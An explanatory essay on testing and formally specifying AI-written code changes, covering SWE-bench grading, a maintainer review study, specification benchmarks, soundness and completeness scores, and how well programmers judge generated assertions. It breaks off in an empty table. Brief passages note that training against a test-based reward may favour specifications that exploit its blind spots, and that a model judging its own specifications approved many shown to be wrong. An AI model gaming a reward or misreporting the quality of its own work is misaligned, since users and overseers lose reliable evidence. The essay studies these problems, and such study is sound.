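A request to change existing code needs two groups of tests. Tests of the new behaviour should fail before the change and pass after it, while tests of everything that should stay the same should pass both before and after. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro both grade changes this way.

Suppose a project has a function that removes every copy of a repeated number, and a user asks an agent to make it keep one copy instead. The agent replaces the function's code with `sorted(set(numbers))`.

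| Input | Expected output | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,2,3,4] | fails | passes |
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | passes | passes |
| [3,1,2] | no test | returns [3,1,2] | returns [1,2,3] |

The failure in the top row is useful because a test that already passed could not show that the agent had changed anything. The middle row checks that lists without repeats come back as before. Both tests give the right result, but the new program also sorts the numbers, which nobody requested. If another part of the project displays the numbers in the order people entered them, that display is now wrong. Users can come to rely on behaviour such as keeping the original order even if nobody has written it down or tested it.

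The second group can also contain tests that ought to fail after the change. If the project has a test that [5,5,5] gives an empty list, the request overrides that test and someone has to delete it. A generated test that enforces an old bug looks much the same, so the developer has to decide case by case which tests still match what users want.

Comparing the old and new programs on random inputs can expose untested changes. Here, both should return the same result for any list without repeats, but they differ on [3,1,2]. It takes work to specify exactly where the behaviour should stay the same. Without that limit, the comparison also flags every difference the user requested.

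In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change could pass. OpenAI's investigating agents flagged this problem in 4.1% of the tasks, while human reviewers named it the most common fault in 9.4%.

Maintainers hold code to a higher standard than passing a project's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

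The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

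Fewer than half of these changes may have missed the request, because the maintainers could reject a change for breaking other code or for poor code quality as well as for not solving the problem. A badly written change may still do exactly what the user wanted. The agents also had no chance to respond to the review, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The opposite error, in which a valid change fails the tests, was rare. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue.

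Newer models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores larger changes against a list of criteria, with open-source maintainers defining what makes a change fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The score is a weighted total that drops to zero if a change fails an essential criterion, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports from that experience that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

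## Writing postconditions and formal specifications from a request

Unlike a test, a postcondition can catch errors on inputs that nobody thought to try. To write one, a model has to work out from the request which inputs are permitted and how the output must relate to the input. It then has to express both in a form that a machine can check.

### From a request to a contract

One of the tasks that Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give to models is to remove the element at a given position from a list of whole numbers and leave the rest in order. Positions count from 0, so removing position 2 from [1,2,3,4,5] gives [1,2,4,5]. If `s` is the list and `k` the position, the conditions in Python could be:

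```python
assert 0 <= k < len(s)
assert len(result) == len(s) - 1
assert all(result[i] == s[i] for i in range(k))
assert all(result[i] == s[i + 1] for i in range(k, len(result)))
```

The first line is the precondition, which checks that position `k` exists before the function runs. The other three lines form the postcondition. The result must be one element shorter than the original list, the elements before position `k` must be unchanged, and the elements after it must have moved one place to the left. If the function modifies `s` in place, the assertions need a copy of the original list for comparison.

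Ye and colleagues write the same conditions in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs:

```
k < s.size

result.size = s.size - 1 ∧
(∀ i, i < k → result[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
(∀ i, i < result.size → i ≥ k → result[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and ∀ means "for every". `s[i]!` is the element at position `i`, and the exclamation mark lets Lean accept the expression without a proof that this position exists. The line that starts with `(∀ i, i < k` therefore means that the result and the original list have the same element at every position `i` before `k`. Python checks its version on one list at a time while the program runs, whereas a proof in Lean can cover all lists.

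Each part of the postcondition rules out a different mistake: [1,2,4] has the wrong length, [2,2,4,5] changes an element before the gap, and [1,2,4,4] has a wrong element after the gap. Together, the three parts determine the result for every list and position. With tests, someone has to work out the expected output for each new list, and a program that passes may still fail on the next one. However, a wrong condition can affect every input, rather than just one as a wrong test does.

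### Postconditions for small functions and real bugs

Endres and colleagues measured how well models from 2023 could write postconditions as ordinary assertions. Each prompt contained a function's header and description, and half also included a program. Without explicit instructions, the models tended to write tests of single inputs instead of general conditions. One version of the prompt left the scope open, and the models usually tried to cover everything. The other version asked for a simple postcondition about one aspect of the function.

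In one task, a function must replace each space in a text with an underscore, but replace any run of more than two spaces with a single hyphen. GPT-4's simple postcondition required only that the result contain no spaces. This is sound, but a program that deletes all the spaces would satisfy it. GPT-4's fuller postcondition also prohibited two underscores in a row, so it would reject the correct output for two consecutive spaces.

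The researchers used the 164 HumanEval tasks with an average of 775 tests each. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference program satisfied it on every test. To measure how many bugs it could catch, they used faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, some with accidental bugs and some with deliberate ones, and counted how many violated the postcondition. The table shows the results for prompts without a program.

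| Model and prompt | Correct postconditions | Tasks with a correct one among ten | Faulty programs that a correct one rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| GPT-4, open scope | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5, simple | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5, open scope | 46% | 87% | 72% |
| StarChat, simple | 25% | 85% | 24% |
| StarChat, open scope | 21% | 82% | 24% |

When both GPT models were asked for simpler postconditions, more of the postconditions were correct, but they caught fewer bugs. Many of the simple ones were close to trivial. In a sample of 900 postconditions from GPT-4, 47% checked the result's type, such as whether it was a whole number. Type checks rejected only 27% of faulty programs on average, compared with 89% for equations that related the output to another value.

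Endres and colleagues then tried the method on 525 real bugs from Java projects. For each function that developers had changed to fix a bug, the models wrote ten postconditions per prompt. A postcondition caught the bug if it failed on the old version and passed all tests on the fixed one. Together, the postconditions from two models and two prompts caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47, or 9%.

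One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its documentation set a maximum line width, but the program indented later lines without counting the extra spaces. GPT-4 turned the documentation into the condition that no line may exceed the width, which the buggy program violated.

In practice, such catches would be harder to recognise. With the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% passed the tests on the fixed code, so nearly half of those that compiled were wrong. A developer without the fixed version would have to work out whether each failure came from the code or the postcondition.

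Postconditions also miss some kinds of bug. TOGA, an earlier system that predicts the expected results of generated tests, caught 42 of the 525 bugs, only five of which were among the 64 that postconditions caught. Most of TOGA's catches involved an unexpected or missing exception, an error signal that interrupts a function. The postconditions could not describe exceptions because they applied only when a function returned normally. Daikon, a specification-mining tool, produced a condition that exposed the bug in only three of the 101 cases caught by postconditions or TOGA. Two of those three conditions did not hold in general, including one that required a result to be about 1 or 1.5, the only values that had occurred in the tests.

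### Data structures, C programs and parsers

Models can also write invariants for whole data structures. For example, if a linked list stores its number of items in a field called `size`, the invariant is that `size` equals the number of items actually in the list. Every operation can rely on this when it starts and must leave it true when it ends. A deletion that doesn't reduce `size` violates the invariant.

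Lahiri reports that the ClassInvGen system generates invariants for C++ data structures better than either Daikon or a model prompted directly. VeriStruct, a system for the verification language Verus, works on whole modules and has verified nearly all the functions in 11 of them, including hash maps and linked lists.

Longer programs need many supporting conditions. A person may want to prove one property of a C program, but the verifier also needs conditions for the functions and loops on which that property depends. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, generate these as follows:

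1. SpecSyn divides the program into parts and orders them so that each part comes after the parts it uses.
2. For each part, a model plans in words which conditions are needed, then writes them in ACSL, a specification language for C.
3. A verifier checks the conditions against the code, and the model repairs any that the verifier cannot prove.
4. SpecSyn makes small changes to the code that alter its behaviour. If the verifier still accepts the conditions for an altered program, the model has to add a condition that captures the difference.
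5. SpecSyn moves on when the conditions reject at least 75% of the altered programs, or after five rounds.

On 50 C files averaging 456 lines, 97% of the conditions SpecSyn wrote with GPT-5 were correct for the code, and its conditions covered 76% of those people had written for the same files. OpenAI's Codex agent, using the same model, reached 88% and 68%. Without the fourth step, SpecSyn's coverage fell to 63%. On a separate set of programs, the verifier could prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties using SpecSyn's conditions, compared with 883 using Codex's. SpecSyn took about two hours per file.

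"Correct" here means correct for the existing code. If that code implements the request wrongly, the conditions would describe the wrong behavior, as they would in specification mining. The user's intent is represented only in the target properties, some of which people had translated from documentation and tests. SpecSyn reduces the work of proving a property that someone has already stated, but it doesn't infer what the user wants.

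3DGen writes its specifications in a small language called 3D. A 3D specification might state that the first byte of a message gives the number of bytes that follow. A compiler called EverParse then turns the specification into a C or Rust parser that accepts exactly this format and never reads outside its own memory. The 20 network formats include DNS, which translates website names into addresses.

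If the standard includes the first byte in the message length and the model does not, the compiler will produce a memory-safe parser that expects one byte too many. 3DGen's generated tests are meant to expose such mistakes. The approach suits data formats because a few kinds of rules can describe them almost completely.

### Scores for writing specifications

Several benchmarks score specification writing separately from coding and proving. VERINA has 189 tasks in Lean, and CLEVER has 161, adapted from HumanEval. *VeriContest*, by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), uses 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust, with specifications for Verus. *Verus-SpecGym*, by Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), uses 581 problems of the same kind, but lets an agent run the verifier and revise its work before submitting.

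CLEVER accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification. The others mainly test specifications on correct and incorrect examples.

| Benchmark | Best model | Specifications accepted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | o4-mini | 51.0% | One attempt |
| CLEVER, 2025 | Several | 1.9% | Ten minutes per task |
| CLEVER, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | Agent, up to three runs |
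| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | One attempt |
| Verus-SpecGym | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | Agent with feedback |

In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 did much worse at writing specifications than at writing code, which it got right for 97.5% of the problems, but 72% of its failed specifications contained syntax errors. About 83% of its specifications without syntax errors were right. Models have seen far less Verus than ordinary Rust, and in VeriContest they could not correct their syntax errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 22.6% of specifications right there, compared with 77.8% in Verus-SpecGym, where it could use the verifier. The problems differ, but feedback on syntax probably explains much of the gap. Even with feedback, the other frontier models in Verus-SpecGym reached only 51–58%.

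Faulty reference specifications also contribute to the low CLEVER scores. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark and found errors in the reference specifications of 80 of the 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that fitted the description for 98.8% of the tasks, although this figure relies on the agent's own judgement, which the researchers only inspected. CLEVER accepted its specifications for 81% of the 80 tasks with sound references.

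A further 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, and the agent had chosen a different one from the reference. To address this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 tasks on which its previous run had failed. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15, for 11 tasks, matched the reference. Many of the references were faulty, so few matches were to be expected, but listing readings clearly did not replace knowing which one the author wanted.

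VeriContest's 1,006 specifications needed many corrections too. Its creators wrote 91 by hand and had an agent draft the rest for expert review, and their checks found errors in 132 of the total.

*VerifyThisBench*, by Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), has 154 harder tasks from a verification competition, but it scores the specification, code and proof together. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 3.6% of them on its first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback. A task counts as passed when the verifier reports no errors, so a program with a trivial specification could pass.

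All these scores are for models from spring 2026 or earlier, and models have become much better at proving since. GPT-5.5 could prove only 13.8% of VeriContest's programs correct in one attempt. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had used Lean to prove all 1,007 programs in a slightly earlier version of the benchmark. But the model was given the specifications, and no one appears to have published scores for how well models of its generation write them.

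### Typical errors

Many errors are misuses of the specification language. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) traced the causes of 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 54% were of this kind. In more than half of the Java cases, the models applied `\old`, which refers to a value before the function ran, to variables that did not exist yet. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined specifications for a C and Java verifier and found that 44% of the errors in preconditions, postconditions and their helper definitions broke the language's rules. These errors waste time but do little other harm, because the tools usually report them. The errors below can remain even when a proof succeeds.

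As with tests, a model given a program may copy its behaviour into the specification. Given the faulty leap-year program `year % 4 == 0`, it might write the postcondition `result == (year % 4 == 0)`, which the program always satisfies. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models with a requirement and a faulty program. Most of the specifications correctly failed verification or were invalid, but some let the faulty program pass. Of the GPT-5.5 specifications that let it pass, 82% copied the program's error and the rest were too weak. Ye and colleagues found no sign of copying when they supplied correct programs, but their models were older and their prompt discouraged copying.

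Another error is to write an implication in only one direction. Lahiri describes a GPT-4 specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

This means that every number in the result must be in both lists. It does not require the result to include every number that is in both lists, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` ("if and only if") adds this requirement.

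The same error occurred in a draft specification for VeriContest. The task is to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices by making two kinds of burger, and to return an empty list if this is impossible. The draft required a solution to exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but it allowed an empty list when a solution existed.

Models also add constraints that nobody asked for. For example, GPT-4 prohibited two underscores in a row. Such constraints caused 34% of the errors in *POSTCONDBENCH*. An extra constraint makes a verifier reject correct programs, and an agent that relies on the specification may then break a correct program while trying to repair it.

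Preconditions are easy to forget because requests often leave them implicit. One VeriContest task asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program that passed every test, and the verifier accepted its proof. But the specification did not require the list to be sorted, and its only postcondition was that the result have two entries, so almost any two numbers would have satisfied it.

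Of GPT-5.5's VeriContest specifications that had no syntax errors but were still wrong, about 70% were wrong only in the precondition. Some of these errors would matter little elsewhere, because VeriContest requires the exact limits of the competition problem, such as a maximum list length of 100,000.

A precondition can also be too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a function that switches the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that excluded valid characters such as "+" and "~". Its postcondition required a lowercase letter to become a capital letter, but not necessarily the matching one, and required nothing for other characters. A verifier still accepted the function.

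A postcondition that accepts too much can let wrong programs pass, whereas a precondition that accepts too much may cause a correct program to fail, because the program has to handle inputs that the user never meant to give it. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes in preconditions and postconditions with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent.

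| Faulty condition | Example that exposes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition: each number is larger than the one before | [10,20,20,20,30], find 20 | Excludes a valid list |
| Precondition: only the length is correct | [3,2,3], find 2 | Admits an unsorted list |
| Postcondition: the result is always a position in the list | [10,20,20,20,30], find 24, result −1 | Rejects the right answer |
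| Postcondition: the number occurs at the returned position | [10,20,20,20,30], find 20, result 3 | Accepts a wrong answer, since the first position is 1 |

Examples like these can also help a model correct its own specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs. Three preconditions were too weak, including one that didn't require a list to be non-empty, and one postcondition was too strict. After the researchers added examples that the verifier should reject, the model corrected all four.

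### Requests that are hard to put in this form

The benchmarks favour functions that take simple values and return a single simple value. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 competition problems and excluded 63% before attempting a specification, mostly because the problems needed complex data structures or features that Verus did not support, such as decimal arithmetic. Ma and colleagues left out C functions whose behaviour depends on the operating system. High scores on the remaining tasks therefore provide little evidence about ordinary applications.

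A postcondition relates the output to the input and usually doesn't limit the running time. The VeriContest task about positions in a sorted list requires a fast search that repeatedly halves the list. Its reference specification omits this requirement, so a program that looks at every number also satisfies it, and the benchmark enforces speed with a separate time limit. Specifications can also lead models to write slower code. Claude Opus 4.7's programs almost never exceeded the limit when it received only the task descriptions, but 42 of 1,006 did when it also received the specifications. Xie and colleagues suggest that models translate "for every" conditions directly into loops instead of looking for an efficient method.

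Parts of a request for a user interface may be checkable, such as a requirement that every button fit on the screen. "Make the settings page easier to use" gives no such condition, so the user has to try the page. Interfaces also respond to events over time, and a function that handles a click may return before its work is finished. Checking a condition when the function returns is then too early. Lahiri counts such event handlers among the open problems.

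Some behaviour involves several function calls. If a program puts 5 on a stack and then removes the top item, it should get 5 back. A test can state this directly, but a postcondition for the removal alone needs a record of what the program added earlier.

Even simple postconditions are unreliable when operations run concurrently. A natural postcondition for withdrawing £10 is that the balance is £10 lower than before. If someone else deposits £50 during the withdrawal, the balance ends up £40 higher and the check fails, even though both operations worked correctly. The specification has to cover the operations together, for example by requiring the final balance to equal the starting balance plus all deposits minus all withdrawals.

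## Measuring whether a specification says enough and not too much

A model can write a postcondition for "remove duplicates", but only the user can say whether it describes the intended behaviour. Many users cannot read such formulas, and even experts miss errors in them. Researchers therefore score specifications against something easier to judge, usually a list of right and wrong outputs, and use the score as a proxy for the user's verdict.

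Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, considered and rejected several simpler proxies. Running a program's tests shows nothing about its specification. Proving that the program meets the specification doesn't help either, because every program meets the specification `true`. Checking for equivalence with an expert's reference specification gives only a yes or no, so a nearly complete specification fails just as `true` does.

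### Scoring a specification with tests

Lahiri's own measures need only tests. Let *T* be a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a right output *o*, and let *S*(*i*, *o*) be true if the specification *S* accepts that output for that input. Then

*S* is sound on *T* if *S*(*i*, *o*) is true for every test in *T*.

To measure completeness, replace each right output with several mutated outputs *o′*, and let *M* be the set of all the resulting pairs (*i*, *o′*). Then

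completeness of *S* = (number of pairs in *M* for which *S*(*i*, *o′*) is false) / (number of pairs in *M*).

A specification has to do well on both soundness and completeness. For example, `true` is sound but scores 0 for completeness, while `false`, which rejects everything, scores 1 for completeness but is unsound.

Neither of Lahiri's formulas involves a program, so a team can use them to evaluate a specification before anyone has written any code. Endres and colleagues had needed a set of faulty programs, because they measured completeness by counting how many of them a postcondition rejected.

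Lahiri's main example is GPT-4's one-way specification for finding the elements two lists share. Experts had labelled it strong, meaning that it captured the request. It requires every number in the result to be in both lists (`==>`) and forbids repeats. The table compares it with the corrected version, which also requires every number in both lists to be in the result (`<==>`). For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the right output is [2,3].

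| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the right output | accepts | accepts |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 2/4 | 4/4 |

Both versions are sound on this test, but the one-way version lets a program leave out common elements. Without the ban on repeats, the two-way version would accept [2,2,3] and score only 3/4.

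If [3,2] is added to the mutated outputs, both versions accept it, and their scores fall to 2/5 and 4/5. If the user wants the elements in their original order, the drop reflects a real gap. But the task description mentions only "the shared elements", not their order. If order doesn't matter, [3,2] is a correct output listed among the wrong ones, and a specification could reach 5/5 only by adding a condition nobody requested. Lahiri notes the same freedom in one of the original tests, where [4,5] and [5,4] are both acceptable. The experiment's list mutations only dropped an element or inserted a random number, so the question of order would never have come up.

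### Testing formulas that cannot be run

The formula with `<==>` makes a claim about every whole number, and a computer cannot try them all. Lahiri's solution is to have the verifier reason about the formula for one concrete input and output. The tool keeps the specification but replaces the body of the function, here in simplified form:

```
{
  assume a[..] == [1,2,3] && b[..] == [2,3,4];
  result := [2,3];
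}
```

The verifier then tries to prove that this result satisfies the specification, and the proof should succeed if the specification is sound. To test completeness, the tool replaces [2,3] with a mutated output such as [2], and the proof should fail.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the verifier may not have found a proof that exists. Lahiri tests mutated outputs only after the verifier has accepted all the correct ones. The proof for a mutated output then differs from the proof for the correct output in a single value, so if it fails, the specification probably rejects the mutated output. Agarwal and colleagues also use the verifier to try to prove that the specification rejects the output. If neither proof succeeds, they translate the specification into ordinary code and run it.

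Concrete values can be hard for a verifier. To confirm that 97 is prime, it must check every possible divisor up to 96, whereas a proof about a whole program usually needs to apply a formula to only a few values. Similarly, if a specification counts the true values in a list by recursion, the verifier must unfold the definition once for each element. Lahiri could check only 64 of 153 specifications, partly for such reasons and partly because the prototype could not read some of the files.

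For most of these, the scores agreed with the experts' labels. Strong specifications usually scored above 0.66 and weak ones below it. The experts correctly labelled one specification for "remove duplicates" as wrong. GPT-4 had written it to keep one copy of each number, and it failed the soundness check because the tests expected every copy of a repeated number to be removed.

At least three specifications labelled strong were incomplete. The one for common elements scored 0.6. Another, for the largest difference between two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept a million as the answer for most lists. The third again had a one-way implication. Three other specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because of errors in the tests. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the correct specification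 rejected it.

### Turning a postcondition into a program

A loop can check a formula that covers only a limited range, such as the positions in a list. Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, uses such loops to translate Verus postconditions into runnable Rust programs. It then tests each program on correct outputs, which the program should accept, and incorrect outputs, which the program should reject.

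The specification for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list failed this check because it accepted [−9,−8]. It did not require each position to be at least 0 or, if the number was missing, −1. Post2Exe converted 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions and found 60 incomplete ones, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. Reviewers examined the other 152 by hand and found 13 more.

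Post2Exe's conversion fails on 5% of the easy LeetCode problems, 12% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones, so experts have to judge many of the most difficult postconditions without its help. Two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit by having a model write a separate, runnable postcondition in Lean when the original cannot run. If the two are proved equivalent, test results for the runnable one also apply to the original. The paper's specifications for 3,037 LeetCode problems had all passed the tests and a review by language models before anyone attempted the proofs. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the error was in the original postcondition, which the tests had never run.

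A completeness score also depends on where the wrong outputs come from. Xie and colleagues had a model write subtly faulty programs for each problem, with mistakes such as stopping one element too early, and kept those that passed some tests but not all. They collected these programs' wrong outputs, then made more by slightly changing the code and the correct outputs. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs.

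Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a competition site where participants try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs. If a program gave a wrong answer to such an input, the answer became a test that the specification should reject. Rejected inputs served to test the precondition. When specifications only had to accept valid inputs and right outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of the problems. When they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, it passed on 58%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the drop was only from 82% to 78%. (Agarwal and colleagues call the first property completeness and the second soundness, the reverse of Lahiri's usage.)

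### Altering the program instead of the output

When a verified program already exists, a tool can alter the program and check whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied this method to 794 Dafny programs and identified five weak specifications after some of the surviving alterations were examined by hand. The manual work was necessary because an alteration may leave a program's behaviour unchanged, in which case the verifier should accept it.

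*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is weak, the tool produces a second program that also satisfies it, and an input on which this program and the original give different outputs. One specification, for the number of rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, but the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that it allows only one output for each input.

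For 218 functions from the collection that Lahiri had examined, people had labelled 185 specifications strong, but 19 of these turned out to allow more than one output. This is a fault only if the request has a single right answer. The two-way specification for common elements would count as weak because it allows both [2,3] and [3,2]. For this reason, Lahiri had decided against requiring a unique output for each test.

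A specification can allow only one output per input and still require the wrong one. People had labelled one specification in the collection weak, but DafnyCert proved that it allowed only one output per input. Inspection confirmed this, but also showed that the specified behaviour differed from what the task described.

The tool's results also show that a score based on altered programs can be misleading. In a larger set of 3,910 functions, 324 had such a score but no automatic proof that their specification was strong or weak. Silva and colleagues settled these cases separately and found 72 strong specifications, 61 of which had accepted at least one altered program because some alterations had no effect. Another 21 specifications had rejected every altered program but were weak. These were the hardest cases, so the score is probably more reliable on ordinary ones.

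### Comparing code, documentation and annotations

Clover looks for contradictions instead of wrong outputs. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, start with a program, a description of it in ordinary language, and its formal annotations, meaning the precondition and postcondition. If all three describe the same behaviour, a model should be able to reconstruct each from either of the others. Clover makes six checks, using GPT-4 as the model:

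| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| Annotations | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and Clover compares its outputs with the original's on five inputs |
| Description | Code | The same |
| Description | Annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny proves them equivalent to the originals |
| Annotations | Description | GPT-4 writes a new description, then judges if it means the same as the original |
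| Code | Description | The same |

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each, for example by weakening the annotations or changing the description. Dafny alone would have accepted all 240 faulty versions, because the code in each still satisfied its annotations. Clover accepted none of them. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when it ran each check once, and 52 (87%) when a check could succeed on any of ten attempts. Most of the wrongly rejected programs failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

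Clover could handle 33 of 50 programs written by other people. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty. Clover can also select from a model's attempts. GPT-4 made 20 attempts at writing code and annotations from each of the 60 descriptions, and for 41 descriptions at least one attempt was correct. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 descriptions and never accepted an incorrect one.

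The checks that compare two descriptions are lenient, since GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added details. When Sun and colleagues weakened the annotations and the description together, the check from annotations to description rejected only 4 of the 60 programs in ten attempts, and the other checks rejected the rest.

Clover cannot catch a misreading that the description, code and annotations all share. If all three interpret "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, all six checks should pass, even if the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely. Sun and colleagues didn't test cases where all three were consistent but wrong. They also require the description to determine one output for every input, and "remove duplicates" doesn't.

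### How a faulty specification can get a perfect score

The choice of mutated outputs can completely hide a weakness in a specification. For common elements, suppose the four mutated outputs are [2,3,4], [2,3,9], [7,2,3] and [2,5,3]. Each contains a number that is not in both lists, so the one-way specification rejects them all and scores 4/4. If the mutated outputs are instead [2], [3] and the empty list, it accepts all three and scores 0/3. Lahiri argues that mutated outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make, but nobody knows how often each kind of mistake occurs in a given project. For a function that returns only true or false, there is no choice to make because each input has just one wrong output.

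A perfect score on a few inputs is also weak evidence about other inputs. The faulty leap-year postcondition `result == (year % 4 == 0)` would get a perfect score if the only tests were 2023 and 2024. So would a specification that required the right output for those two years and allowed any output for every other year.

More tests help, though with diminishing returns. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) points out that even Post2Exe cannot detect a missing requirement that no test exercises.

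The source of the right outputs also matters. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains them by running an existing program, so its score measures how closely a specification describes that program. In its example, a function returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A specification that excludes empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element rejects one of four wrong outputs. One that also covers empty lists and requires the result to be an element of the list whenever the list is non-empty rejects three, but still allows the fourth, which is 99 for an empty list. A user who will never pass an empty list may not care about that output, and Sun and colleagues exclude empty lists in their own, correct specification for the same task.

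SpecRL uses this score as a reward when training a model to write specifications. This makes the score's blind spots more serious, because training may favour specifications that exploit them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may reject every wrong output it is tested on only because the tests missed its weakness. They therefore have a model look for wrong behaviour that the specification might still accept, and add tests for it.

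AuXSpec also trains models with a test-based reward. After training, its larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, solved 90% of VERINA's specification tasks within four attempts, up from 22%. During training, language models also judge whether each specification is faithful to the task, but such judges can be wrong too. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

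Tests that share the specification's misreading are harder to guard against. If a model's postcondition and tests for "remove duplicates" both require keeping one copy of each repeated element, the postcondition passes as sound and can reject every mutated output. Those outputs may include [1,3,4], the one the user wants. Proving two versions of a specification equivalent doesn't expose such an error either. Experts who reviewed 300 of the AuXSpec problems found nine in which the original and runnable postconditions shared a misunderstanding.

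Someone outside this loop has to supply or confirm the correct outputs. A user can expose the misread postcondition without reading a formula by confirming that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]. If the user confirms [1,2,3,4] by mistake, the same calculation gives the misread postcondition a perfect score and marks the correct one as unsound.

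## Whether programmers can judge tests and specifications they did not write

All the methods described so far need someone to approve a test, pick an option or agree to a condition. Most of the experiments replaced this person with a program that never made a mistake, but real reviewers make plenty. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, start with a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Their example of a model's postcondition for it, with the variables renamed, is:

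```python
assert not result or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
                         for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

In words, either the result is false, or the list contains two unequal numbers closer than the threshold. Readers may want to look for the errors before reading on.

The assertion has two faults. Given the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return true, because the distance between the two numbers is 0. But `x != y` compares the numbers' values instead of their positions in the list, so it skips this pair, and the assertion rejects the right answer. The assertion is also incomplete. It passes whenever the function returns false, because `not result` is then true, so it would accept a program that always returns false.

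In the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, 77% of the programmers who saw a correct postcondition for this function recognised it as correct, but 18% of those who saw an incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

### The survey of 86 programmers

The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten items. An item consisted of a short HumanEval function with its description and code, a postcondition that a model had written for Endres and colleagues, and usually a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants were to assume the code was right. They said whether the postcondition described its behaviour correctly, how completely it did so, and how confident they were.

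The survey used 26 functions, each with one right and one wrong postcondition. Every postcondition came in five versions: with no comment, or with a comment that matched it exactly, was too strict, left something out, or had both faults.

| | Right postconditions | Wrong postconditions |
|---|---|---|
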